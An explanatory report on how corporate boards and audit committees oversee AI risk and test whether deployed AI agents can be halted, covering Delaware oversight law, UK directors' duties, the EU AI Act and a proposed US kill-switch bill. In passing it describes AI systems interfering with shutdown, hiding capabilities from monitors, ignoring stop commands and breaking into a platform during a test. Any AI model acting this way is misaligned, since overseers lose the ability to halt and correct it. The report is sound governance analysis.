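# How boards and audit committees oversee AI risk and check that deployed AI systems can be stopped

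## What boards oversee and what it means to stop an AI system

Companies now give AI systems work that used to require an employee with a login. The companies' directors don't run these systems, but they are accountable for the results. Board oversight of AI means finding out whether managers have the risks under control, including whether the company could stop a system that had gone wrong.

Suppose a consumer lender uses an AI agent to deal with borrowers who have fallen behind on their loans. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages or changing records. This one writes to borrowers, reads their replies and changes their repayment plans within limits the lender has set. It can lower an instalment, move a due date or add months to a loan. Similar products are already on sale. FF News, a financial technology news site, describes voice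 agents from the Vilnius company Chaseit.ai that remind borrowers about missed payments, negotiate repayment plans within the lender's guidelines and pass complex cases to staff.

One evening a faulty update causes the agent to offer unapproved terms to several hundred borrowers an hour. An engineer might know whether the lender could switch it off. The directors, who meet perhaps eight times a year and have never seen the agent's control screen, know only what someone has told or shown them. They may remember reading in a risk report that the agent has a kill switch, a technical control that halts it. They would still not know whether anyone has ever tried the switch, who may use it at night, whether it would stop messages already waiting to go out, or who would deal with the borrowers the next morning.

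According to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), only 18% of directors say the figures they receive linking AI's results and risks to business performance are good or excellent. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, asked about AI in general, not specifically about stopping AI systems.

### Overseeing and managing

The distance between the lender's directors and its agent is deliberate. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* provides that a company's business runs "by or under the direction of" its board. In a company of any size, executives mostly run the business under the board's direction. Directors approve long-term plans, hire and fire the senior executives, and rely on them for nearly everything else. The state's plain-language account, *The Delaware Way*, adds that directors should critically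 examine what managers give them. Courts can in some circumstances hold directors liable for failing to oversee the company.

At the lender, managing the agent means choosing the supplier, setting limits on repayment plans, watching the logs and, if necessary, using the switch to stop the agent. Overseeing it means deciding how much risk the company will accept, asking whether managers have prepared for a fault, requiring evidence, and replacing the chief executive if managers never provide it. A director who logged in and halted the agent would be doing a manager's job, and would then be badly placed to judge the managers' work. The line between the two roles is not perfectly sharp. A board can decide in advance that the agent must halt whenever its error rate passes a certain level, and this is still oversight, even though it determines what an engineer will do when that happens.

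Some countries have a single board of executives and outsiders, while others separate a supervisory board from a management board. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote its corporate governance principles for whichever body governs the company and monitors its managers, and "board" has that meaning for the lender too. The OECD acknowledges that directors who are not executives do not usually see what key managers see. To address this, it recommends giving them access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and to outside advice at the company's expense.

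Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. The audit committee consists mostly or wholly of independent directors, who oversee financial reporting, internal controls, the auditors and often risk. Financial companies commonly have a separate risk committee, so the lender may well have both. PwC describes a typical division in which the full board oversees AI strategy and the audit committee looks at how AI risks fit into the company's wider risk process. Under the OECD's principles, the whole board remains answerable for decisions even when a committee does the work, unless the law provides otherwise.

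Below the board, many companies sort the remaining roles with the Three Lines Model, a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA. The IIA published a new version on 8 July 2026. It keeps the core structure, according to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, and applied to the lender it looks like this:

- The collections department is the first line. It uses the agent every day and owns the risk that comes with it.
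- Risk and compliance specialists are the second line. They advise the collections department, monitor it and challenge its decisions.
- Internal audit is the third line. Its staff test the company's controls independently of the managers who run them, and report to the audit committee.

Risk specialists and internal auditors both review other people's work, but they differ in how independent they are of management. The version of the model that the IIA replaced this year described second-line staff as part of management and never fully independent of it, whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit's independence comes from its tie to the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief audit executive and can meet that person without managers present. It also depends on internal auditors staying out of operations. If they had helped run the lender's shutdown procedure, someone else would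 have to test it and give assurance, which is an independent reviewer's stated conclusion, based on tests, about whether a control works.

Internal audit is the natural choice to test whether the agent can be halted, since its remit can cover any part of the business. But not every company has an internal audit department, and the IIA says internal audit is not mandatory everywhere. A small lender without one would have to pay an outsider to run the test or take management's word that the agent can be halted.

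### What the external audit covers

The external auditor may not have checked whether a lender can halt an AI agent, though directors might assume it has. The auditor is an independent accounting firm that examines the company's annual financial statements and gives an opinion on them. At most large American public companies, it also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), written by an American policy group for the audit profession, describes this as the controls meant to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable. Internal control as a whole also covers the company's operations and its compliance with the law, and the ability to halt an AI agent falls mostly under operations.

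The limits of the auditor's testing are set by *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Under the standard, the auditor starts with the financial statements and finds the accounts where a material misstatement, roughly an error big enough to matter to investors, is reasonably possible. The auditor then identifies the controls that should prevent or catch such an error. The auditor need not test a control if its failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement.

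Suppose the lender's agent wrongly extends 4,000 loans. The auditor needs to know that the loan ledger shows the new terms and that the lender's allowance for bad debts takes account of them. A nightly comparison between the agent's changes and the ledger might be enough to establish this. The accounts would then be right, because the lender did agree to the bad terms and did record them. The auditor would not need to find out whether the agent could be stopped, so the lender could receive a clean audit opinion even if its kill switch did not work.

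This boundary is somewhat flexible. The PCAOB's definition of financial reporting control includes the prevention or timely detection of unauthorised uses of the company's assets that could materially affect the accounts. If an agent can write off large amounts of debt, the audit could therefore cover the limits on its authority. But detection that is timely for the accounts may be too late for borrowers. The Center for Audit Quality gives the example of a control in which a chief financial officer compares budget and spending each month. A monthly review may protect the financial statements, but it would find the lender's fault weeks after the agent had written to thousands of people.

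Cybersecurity offers a close precedent. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), in a leaflet for audit committees, explained that an audit usually covers only some of the systems a business runs on, and that intrusions tend to begin in outer parts of the network that financial auditors do not usually test. Audits have also excluded plans for carrying on after a failure. The American audit standard of 2004, since replaced, stated that business continuity planning was not part of financial reporting control, because such a plan does not affect a company's present ability to record its transactions (quoted in Risk and Resilience Hub, *Taking the Wind out of The BCM Sails?*).

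Paul Munter (2023), then chief accountant at the SEC, the American securities regulator, wrote that he was troubled by managers and auditors who focused too narrowly and disregarded wider problems in a business, such as a data breach in a system outside financial reporting. On that view, an AI agent that ran out of control should prompt an auditor to look harder at the company's controls. But that review would follow an incident, and auditors would not necessarily test beforehand whether the agent could be stopped.

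Under the revised UK governance code, boards should now declare whether their material controls worked at the year-end, according to EY's *Provision 29 The final stretch*. Material controls can include operational ones, so a board could count a mechanism for stopping an AI lending agent among them if it thought the mechanism important enough. The code does not require an auditor's opinion on the declaration.

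### Who built the system, and what it can do

The lender's directors should decide what to ask for based partly on where the agent came from. A developer is a company that builds an AI model or system and often supplies it to others. A deployer uses an AI system in its own business, whoever built it. (The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider" in *Article 3*.) One company can be both, but the lender is only a deployer. It rents the agent from a software firm, which relies on a language model from a third company. The lender can cut off the agent's access to its loan records, but it cannot repair the model and may not learn right away when the model changes.

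According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the voluntary framework that Singapore's government launched in January 2026 applies to companies that deploy AI agents. Those companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents built by someone else.

Whether the system advises or acts also makes a large difference. Two years earlier, the same lender might have used a model that only drafted letters and suggested repayment plans for an employee to send or approve. A fault in that model would have produced bad drafts, and staff could have stopped the model by ignoring it. A faulty message from the agent reaches the borrower before any employee has read it. To stop the agent, the lender has to cut off the tools it uses to act and then find out which tasks it left half done. Some arrangements fall in between. An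 employee who approves 400 suggested plans an hour formally makes the decisions, but the model's mistakes will get through almost as easily as an agent's.

### Kinds of stop

"Switching it off" can mean several things, so a director who is told that the agent can be stopped should ask which one the speaker means.

| Kind of stop | What it does | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Halting everything | Ends all activity at once and cuts off access | Messages and plan changes cease, some of them midway |
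| Pausing | Suspends the work so that it can resume later | Open cases wait until staff release them |
| Removing one permission | Takes away a single tool or source of data | The agent still answers borrowers but cannot change a plan |
| Limiting speed | Caps the number of actions in a given period | The agent can change 20 plans an hour, few enough for staff to check |
| Returning to an earlier version | Puts back software, a model or settings that worked before | Last month's version of the agent takes over |
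| Retiring | Withdraws the system for good | The lender deletes the agent's accounts, ends the contract and keeps the records |

Companies use different names for the ways of stopping an AI system. TechTarget, a technology publisher, calls a complete halt a "hard stop" and a pause a "session quarantine". It also lists circuit breakers, which automatically halt an agent when, for instance, its spending passes a set limit.

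A narrow stop keeps more of the service running, and TechTarget recommends matching the response to the fault, but that requires someone to understand the fault. If the lender removed only the agent's permission to change plans, the agent might keep promising new plans in its messages, and borrowers would start paying under terms that weren't in the ledger. Returning to an earlier version replaces the software but leaves the 4,000 altered loans as they are. The lender would have to reverse those separately, and it couldn't take back messages that borrowers had already read.

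All six kinds of stop, and the kill switch in the directors' risk report, cover only the halt, which is one step of five: detect, decide, halt, repair, and continue by other means. At the lender, a monitoring system or an employee notices the wrong terms. A person with the authority orders a stop. Engineers cut off the agent's actions, and staff then correct the loans and write to the affected borrowers. Meanwhile, the collections department works through the accounts by hand or with simpler software. This fallback usually has to start before the repairs are finished. The time before the halt takes effect largely determines how many borrowers the fault reaches. A company has stop capability when it has proved that it can detect a fault in a running system, decide to stop the system, halt its actions, and carry on the business without it.

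## What the law requires of directors and of AI systems

By May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on whether directors can be liable for failing to oversee AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Directors therefore have to infer whether the law requires stop capability from cases about banking, ice cream and aircraft companies. Those cases concern duties that directors personally owe their company. Newer rules apply to companies and cover AI systems themselves, and some require that people be able to halt a system. Directors who knowingly let their company break these rules could be sued for breaching their duties to the company.

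### The Delaware oversight test

Shareholders who think directors have neglected their duties usually sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholders must first show that the directors could not decide fairly, often because they face a substantial likelihood of being liable themselves. Many oversight cases end at this stage, before anyone gives evidence.

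The leading case is *Caremark*, decided in 1996 by the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court. Shareholders of a health care company claimed that its staff had paid for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients, which federal law forbids, and that the directors should have known. A 1963 ruling had held that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" without some cause for suspicion. The court in *Caremark* read that ruling narrowly. Directors could assume that employees were honest, but they had to make a good-faith effort to see that important information would reach them in time.

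Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard. Justice Holland's opinion in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) sets out two ways in which directors can fail:

- They make no attempt at all to set up a system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention.

Either way, a plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Lawyers call this bad faith, and it is much harder to prove than carelessness. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

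*Stone* shows that a board can miss a major compliance failure and still win. AmSouth, an Alabama bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions linked to a Ponzi scheme. A federal agency found that the board and management had not adequately overseen the bank's anti-money-laundering programme. But the board had approved policies, and the bank had a compliance department of nineteen professionals. The officer in charge had briefed the directors every year for five years, and the audit committee had reviewed the programme each quarter. The shareholders conceded that no warning signs had reached the board, and Holland wrote that they were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

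Under this test, the directors of the lender with the faulty collections agent would be fairly safe from liability after one bad night, provided they had set up a way to hear about the agent's risks. They would be in much more danger if they had never asked anyone to report on the agent, or if internal audit had told them that the kill switch had failed a test and they had knowingly done nothing about it.

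### How courts have applied the test

For years, shareholders who sued directors for failing to oversee a company almost never got past the first stage. That began to change in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. According to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, no system required Blue Bell's managers to tell the board about food safety. They reported on "operational issues" and decided for themselves whether to include food safety. The court thought this inadequate for a risk that was "essential and mission critical". The duty remained modest. Directors had to try to set up reasonable monitoring of the company's central compliance risks, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019),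 and Blue Bell's board had apparently not tried.

Whether an AI agent counts as mission critical would depend on what it does. The lender's agent handles every borrower who has fallen behind, and a lender is most likely to break the law when dealing with those customers, so the board could hardly call the agent's work peripheral. If the lender used another agent only to book meeting rooms, a court would be unlikely to expect the board to hear about it.

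Boeing's directors have faced the test twice, with opposite results. Two 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let shareholders' claims against the directors proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board received no regular safety reports, and that it had treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

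Then, in January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued again. Justice Morgan Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed all the new claims on 13 August 2026, according to Nelles, Traps and colleagues at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The board had created an aerospace safety committee after the crashes (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). The shareholders also argued that the directors had kept ambitious production targets despite knowing of safety risks. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the court answered that the shareholders had not alleged that the targets broke any law, and that knowing of general safety risks did not amount to bad faith.

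A board that deploys AI quickly, despite the common knowledge that AI agents make mistakes, has made a business decision, and its directors can take some comfort from that. The board would be in a different position if it had received a specific warning that this agent had ignored a stop command the month before.

Courts still allow some oversight claims to proceed. After the drug maker Teligent went bankrupt, its successor sued the former directors and officers over their oversight of compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules. A Delaware court allowed most of the case to proceed in September 2025 (Jenner & Block, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). The law firm Akin (2026) reported in February that the head of the Court of Chancery had allowed claims against certain directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, whom shareholders accused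 of failing to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct at work. Debevoise describes a wave of successful claims in the two years after *Marchand* and a more mixed record since 2023. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after events that make headlines.

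Officers can be liable too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight within the area they run. Shareholders had accused the company's global head of human resources of ignoring reports of sexual harassment and of harassing colleagues himself. The court dismissed the claims against the directors that March because they had responded to the problem once they knew of it.

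At the lender, the head of collections or the head of technology would probably learn of a broken kill switch long before any director did. Either could be liable for knowingly keeping quiet about it. Sidley (2026), a law firm, reports that in the Teligent case the court dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored warnings, but let similar claims against two officers continue based on internal communications. The directors still had to answer the claim that they had failed to set up adequate reporting.

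Nearly all these rulings decide only whether a suit may continue, and at that stage the court assumes the facts alleged by the shareholders are true. Those facts often come from the company's own minutes and board papers, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect. If the lender's directors discussed the agent at length but the minutes don't mention it, a court may infer that they never discussed it. The Blue Bell case was the first *Caremark* claim to go through a full trial, and the hearing ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, though days of testimony had raised doubts about how the company reported warning signs.

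### Business risk or breach of law

Blue Bell, Boeing and Teligent all had regulators, and their boards had allegedly failed to oversee compliance with safety law. The case of SolarWinds, a software company, was different. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in its product updates and used it to enter customers' networks, including those of American government agencies. Shareholders argued that the board had neglected cybersecurity, which was surely mission critical for a software supplier.

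The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court later affirmed the decision. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and neither had reported on it to the full board for about two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight but did not see bad faith in it. He also noted that the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds itself broke any law, since the harm came from someone else's crime. He doubted, without deciding, that directors could be liable for failing to monitor a business risk rather than a legal one.

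A 2026 ruling about B. Riley, a financial company, reached a similar conclusion. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports the court's view that oversight duties focus on compliance inside the company and do not require directors to detect misconduct by outsiders, even when the company has a lot of money at stake.

A failure to stop an AI system could count as a business risk or as a violation of law, depending mostly on what the system did before it stopped. If the lender's agent did nothing wrong except grant 4,000 borrowers longer loans than it should have, the lender would lose money, which looks like a business risk. If the agent told borrowers they owed more than they did, or gave worse terms to one ethnic group, the lender would have broken consumer protection or fair lending law, and the case would look much more like Blue Bell's.

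If the lender tried to withdraw the unapproved offers, borrowers might insist that it honour them. They would have some support from a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But a dispute over whether an offer binds the lender is an ordinary commercial dispute, and losing it would not mean the lender had broken the law in the sense that mattered in *SolarWinds*.

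The directors would also lack one of the defences that helped in SolarWinds, where criminals from outside did the damage. The lender's agent works for the lender, with permissions the lender granted. The two cases would closely resemble each other only if a hacker had taken control of the agent.

A consumer lender's board should probably assume that a runaway agent is a legal risk. Lending is so heavily regulated that an agent can hardly send thousands of wrong messages to borrowers without breaking a rule. If a manufacturer's agent orders too much steel, however, its directors would have a good argument that *Caremark* does not apply. Even the lender's directors would be liable only if they had acted in bad faith.

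### Relying on other people's reports

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reports from outside experts, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. In *Stone*, the court likewise treated relying on periodic reports as a way of exercising oversight.

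Suppose the lender's head of technology risk reports that staff halted the agent in a test in March, that its last message went out four minutes after the order, and that nothing has changed since. The directors may rely on that report. They don't have to watch the test or understand the software, and they should still have protection if the report turns out to be wrong. They would lose that protection if they knew a later test had failed, and their claim to it would be weak if their only source was the supplier's salesman.

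The protection extends only to what the report covers. The lender's directors could rely on their risk report as evidence that a kill switch existed, but they had no information about whether it worked, much as Blue Bell's board had no regular reports on food safety.

The law gives directors a reason not to ask hard questions, because the answer may be a warning, and a court can later ask why the board ignored it. *Caremark* limits this incentive, because a board that makes no attempt to get information is in bad faith, but *SolarWinds* showed that a weak reporting system can be enough to avoid liability. In *Stone*, the court defended the high bar for liability on the ground that it makes qualified people more willing to serve as directors. That may be right, but directors in Delaware can avoid liability with much less work than it takes to find out whether an agent can be halted.

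### Directors' duties in the United Kingdom

British directors face a stricter standard on paper. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role. The standard is higher for a director with special knowledge. A former software engineer on the lender's board would have to show more skill in questioning managers about the agent than a colleague from marketing. Shareholders need not prove bad faith, and the Act does not let a company excuse its directors in advance from liability for negligence.

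The Act also has no direct equivalent of section 141(e). British courts accept that directors delegate and may trust competent staff. The High Court set limits on this in a 1999 case about Barings, a London bank that collapsed in 1995 because of one trader's unauthorised deals. It held that directors who delegate must still supervise, and must know enough about the business to do so. A director could take the case as a warning about AI agents too, since the trader's losses grew for a long time while his superiors did not understand what he was doing.

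Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that staff in most organisations already use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. Their paper, *Law at the Speed of AI*, argues that harm from those agents is something a director ought to know about, because directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves. It adds that no responsible director could authorise an agent without some means of limiting and revoking its authority.

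This argument is persuasive for Britain, and for Australia, whose statutes and cases the paper also uses. It is less persuasive for Delaware, although the paper cites *Caremark* and *Marchand* in support. Under *Stone*, directors are liable only if they knew that they were failing in their duties. A Delaware director who should have known about an unapproved agent but did not has probably been careless, and the company may well have excused its directors from liability for carelessness.

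British directors also have a duty to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders. They must consider the likely long-term consequences of their decisions and the interests of employees, among other things. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks at this duty, and its counterparts in other countries, in companies that adopt AI made by others. It treats the choice of whether to deploy AI as part of the board's responsibility for strategy. In its view, the existing duty is flexible enough to cover AI, even though it is rarely enforced.

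The paper is mainly about employees who lose their jobs to AI, and it argues that boards should consult them openly and retrain them where possible. It also suggests that the welfare of the remaining staff could be critical to keeping AI on track. Redundancies can make a system harder to stop. If the lender dismisses its human collectors once the agent is running, it may have nobody to take over when the agent has to be switched off. A board that considers the long-term consequences of redundancies, as the Act requires, ought to ask who would do the collectors' work while the agent is off.

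The stricter British standard does not necessarily lead to more lawsuits. Directors owe these duties to the company, so an employee or a borrower cannot sue for a breach, and shareholders need a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf. A court may also excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably. A director may be more likely to face a claim from a liquidator after the company fails than from a shareholder while it is still trading.

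### Rules written for AI systems

Company law does not require a lender to fit a kill switch, but rules on particular technologies sometimes do. European trading firms, for example, must already be able to cancel all their open orders at once. For AI in general, such rules are new or still to come. Those that boards see most often include two articles of the EU AI Act, guidance from American bank regulators, and a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

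| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Law, but the duty does not apply yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Law, but the duty does not apply yet |
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Banks, but not for generative or agentic AI | Guidance, without the force of law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that earn large sums from offering the costliest AI systems | Proposal, in a House committee |

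### The EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), override the output, and stop the system. The Act describes a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. For the lender's agent, a safe state would presumably mean that no loan is left with its terms only partly changed.

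Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to monitor how the system runs. If a deployer has reason to think that the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. A company can't suspend a system it doesn't know how to stop, so the article in effect requires a working way to stop the system and a person with the authority to use it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

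These duties cover only high-risk systems, so the lender would have to work out whether its agent is one. Annex III of the Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. An agent that judges what each borrower can afford and sets a plan accordingly probably does this, but one that only moves due dates by a fixed number of days probably doesn't. The Act can also apply to a lender outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

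Adding a human approver would not necessarily take the agent out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to Bauer, an approver makes no difference if that person cannot in fact overturn the system's output. Bauer also cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The clinicians were trained specialists looking at one scan at a time, so an employee who approves 400 repayment plans an hour is unlikely to do better.

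Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, sees a basic weakness in Article 14. A regulator can check that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but it can't easily tell whether the overseer would catch a mistake. That criticism is fair for an overseer's judgement but weaker for the ability to stop a system, since anyone can order a halt in a drill and measure what happens.

Both articles were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed this. Bauer gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III, which would include the lender's agent if it assesses creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until then, whether a company's human oversight is real will depend mostly on its contracts.

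Article 26 could also change the position of directors in Delaware. Today, a board that knows its agent cannot be halted may be able to call this a business risk. Once Article 26 applies in December 2027, the same board would know that the company could not meet a legal duty, if the agent is high-risk and serves borrowers in the EU. A shareholder could then argue that the case was closer to Blue Bell's than to SolarWinds'. No court has tested this argument.

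### American guidance for banks

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 26. For years the closest equivalent, at least for lenders, has been the bank regulators' guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The regulators issued new guidance in April 2026 that excludes generative and agentic AI.

At a bank with an agent like the lender's, the guidance would therefore cover the statistical model that scores borrowers but not the agent that writes to them and changes their loans. Regulators could still act if the bank ran the agent unsafely, because their powers extend to unsafe practices of any kind. But the agent could go unreviewed if directors assume that the bank's model risk team reviews every AI system, while the team lists only the models that the guidance covers.

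If the lender is not a bank, the guidance does not address it, but its banking partners may ask it to follow similar practices.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American proposal that deals most directly with stopping is H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It has two coverage tests, and a company must meet both:

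- The AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices.
- The company offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and with its affiliates took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, so the companies it covers could change.

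Companies that met the tests would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving work to a backup or an earlier version. These milder steps are similar to the ways a deployer like the lender can stop a system.

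A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill counts four kinds of event, all of them outside structured testing:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
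- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

Only the second has a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the fourth could cover quite small incidents, and much would depend on the department's rules.

After an incident, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is narrower because it requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred.

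A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance itself, for instance by inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties would run to $2 million a day for most breaches and $20 million a day for breaches of the section on emergency orders.

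Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered this breach, because it excludes incidents inside structured tests and applies to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

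At the end of November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. If it hasn't passed by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill would almost certainly not cover the lender, since it doesn't earn $500 million a year by offering an AI system to others. But the lender's agent depends on a language model from a company that the bill might well cover. If the government ordered that company to shut the model down, the agent would stop too, and the lender might get no advance notice. An appeal by the developer would not keep the model running in the meantime, so the collections department would need its fallback that day.

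## Which directors oversee AI and what information reaches them

Under Delaware law, directors are expected to try to set up a reporting system, but they can decide who receives the reports. The lender's full board could oversee the collections agent itself or assign it to an audit, risk or technology committee. The choice affects how much time directors spend on the agent and whether anyone outside management checks the information they receive about it.

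### Where AI oversight can sit

Most boards at first oversee AI as a full board instead of assigning it to a committee. The 2025 survey behind the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report* drew 237 responses, mostly from the boards of American public companies. Accounting Today's *Audit committees eye cybersecurity, risk management* reports that the full board had primary oversight of AI governance for 58% of respondents and the audit committee for 20%, up from 14% a year earlier.

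When the full board oversees AI, it can weigh what an AI agent earns against the harm it might do, because the board also decides strategy. No director can assume that a committee is handling the subject. But a board that meets eight times a year might give AI half an hour, most of it on growth and returns, and directors may each leave the subject to the others. Early in 2025, Deloitte's *Board Practices Quarterly* (2025) asked where primary oversight of AI lay within the board. The most common answer among 60 respondents was that neither the board nor a committee expressly had it.

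Internal audit reports to the audit committee, so committee members can ask for a test of the kill switch without going through the managers who run the agent. Niemann, who leads EY's forum for audit committees, found that 78% of the very large American companies in his review had already assigned cybersecurity oversight to the audit committee. According to Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026), two-thirds of the audit partners in a spring 2026 survey said that the audit committees they dealt with had raised the company's use of AI unprompted.

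But these committees are busy, and companies choose their members mainly for financial experience. In PwC's *Audit Committee Survey Insights 2026* (2026), 95% of Danish audit committees called financial reporting a core task. Grant Thornton's *The audit committee brief* describes British committees as strong in finance, with gaps in cyber and AI. In the 2026 American survey, Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, 82% of close to 250 audit committee members described their own oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited. Niemann also found that when another committee oversees AI, companies tend to describe that oversight in more detail and write it into the committee's charter more often.

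A risk committee is supposed to look further ahead. Bank Director's *Here's What Bankers Are Asking About Risk Committees* suggests that, on technology, the audit committee should check compliance with current rules and good practice, while the risk committee concentrates on looming threats. The lender's risk committee could set limits on the agent before anything went wrong. But it would depend more on risk specialists, who are part of management. Many companies outside finance have no risk committee.

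Technology committees are even less common. PwC reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 15% in 2021. Their members can follow the technical detail and have time for it. But the committee may also be in charge of the company's push to adopt AI, and directors who have championed an AI agent are badly placed to ask whether it should be shut down.

The audit committee is best placed to oversee whether the agent can be stopped, because it can get an independent test. The risk committee could still set the agent's limits, as long as the two committees share what they learn. Otherwise, the audit committee might hear in March that the kill switch had failed, and the risk committee, without knowing this, might let the agent change larger loans in April.

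### How a fault travels up to the board

Whichever committee oversees the agent learns about it only from documents that other people write. The faulty update shows what can happen to the facts before they reach the committee. The update goes live at 9 p.m. on a Tuesday in mid-January. The agent then offers unapproved terms to 400 borrowers an hour until staff halt it at 7 a.m. the next day, after 4,000 offers.

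At 9.40 p.m. a monitoring tool detects unusually long loan extensions and sends an alert to a shared mailbox. The tool has produced a dozen false alarms that month, so the engineer on duty leaves the alert for the morning.

At eight, another engineer records the fault in the incident log. The lender grades incidents by how long a system was unavailable. The agent was available all night, so the fault gets the second-lowest of four grades. The form has no field for the number of borrowers affected or the time it took to stop the agent.

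The agent made 200,000 offers in January, and 4,000 of them broke policy. The monthly risk report shows 98% compliance, above the 97% target, and marks it green, although compliance was close to zero during the fault.

The audit committee meets in late April and receives a paper on the whole first quarter. The quarter included 600,000 offers, so the same 4,000 errors now give a higher compliance rate of 99.3%. The head of collections, whose department runs the agent, adds a sentence saying that staff promptly contained one incident.

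The committee spends four minutes on the paper, and its minutes record that members noted the report on technology risk. In May the chair tells the full board there is nothing to raise. A shareholder who later inspected the minutes would find no sign that any director had discussed the fault.

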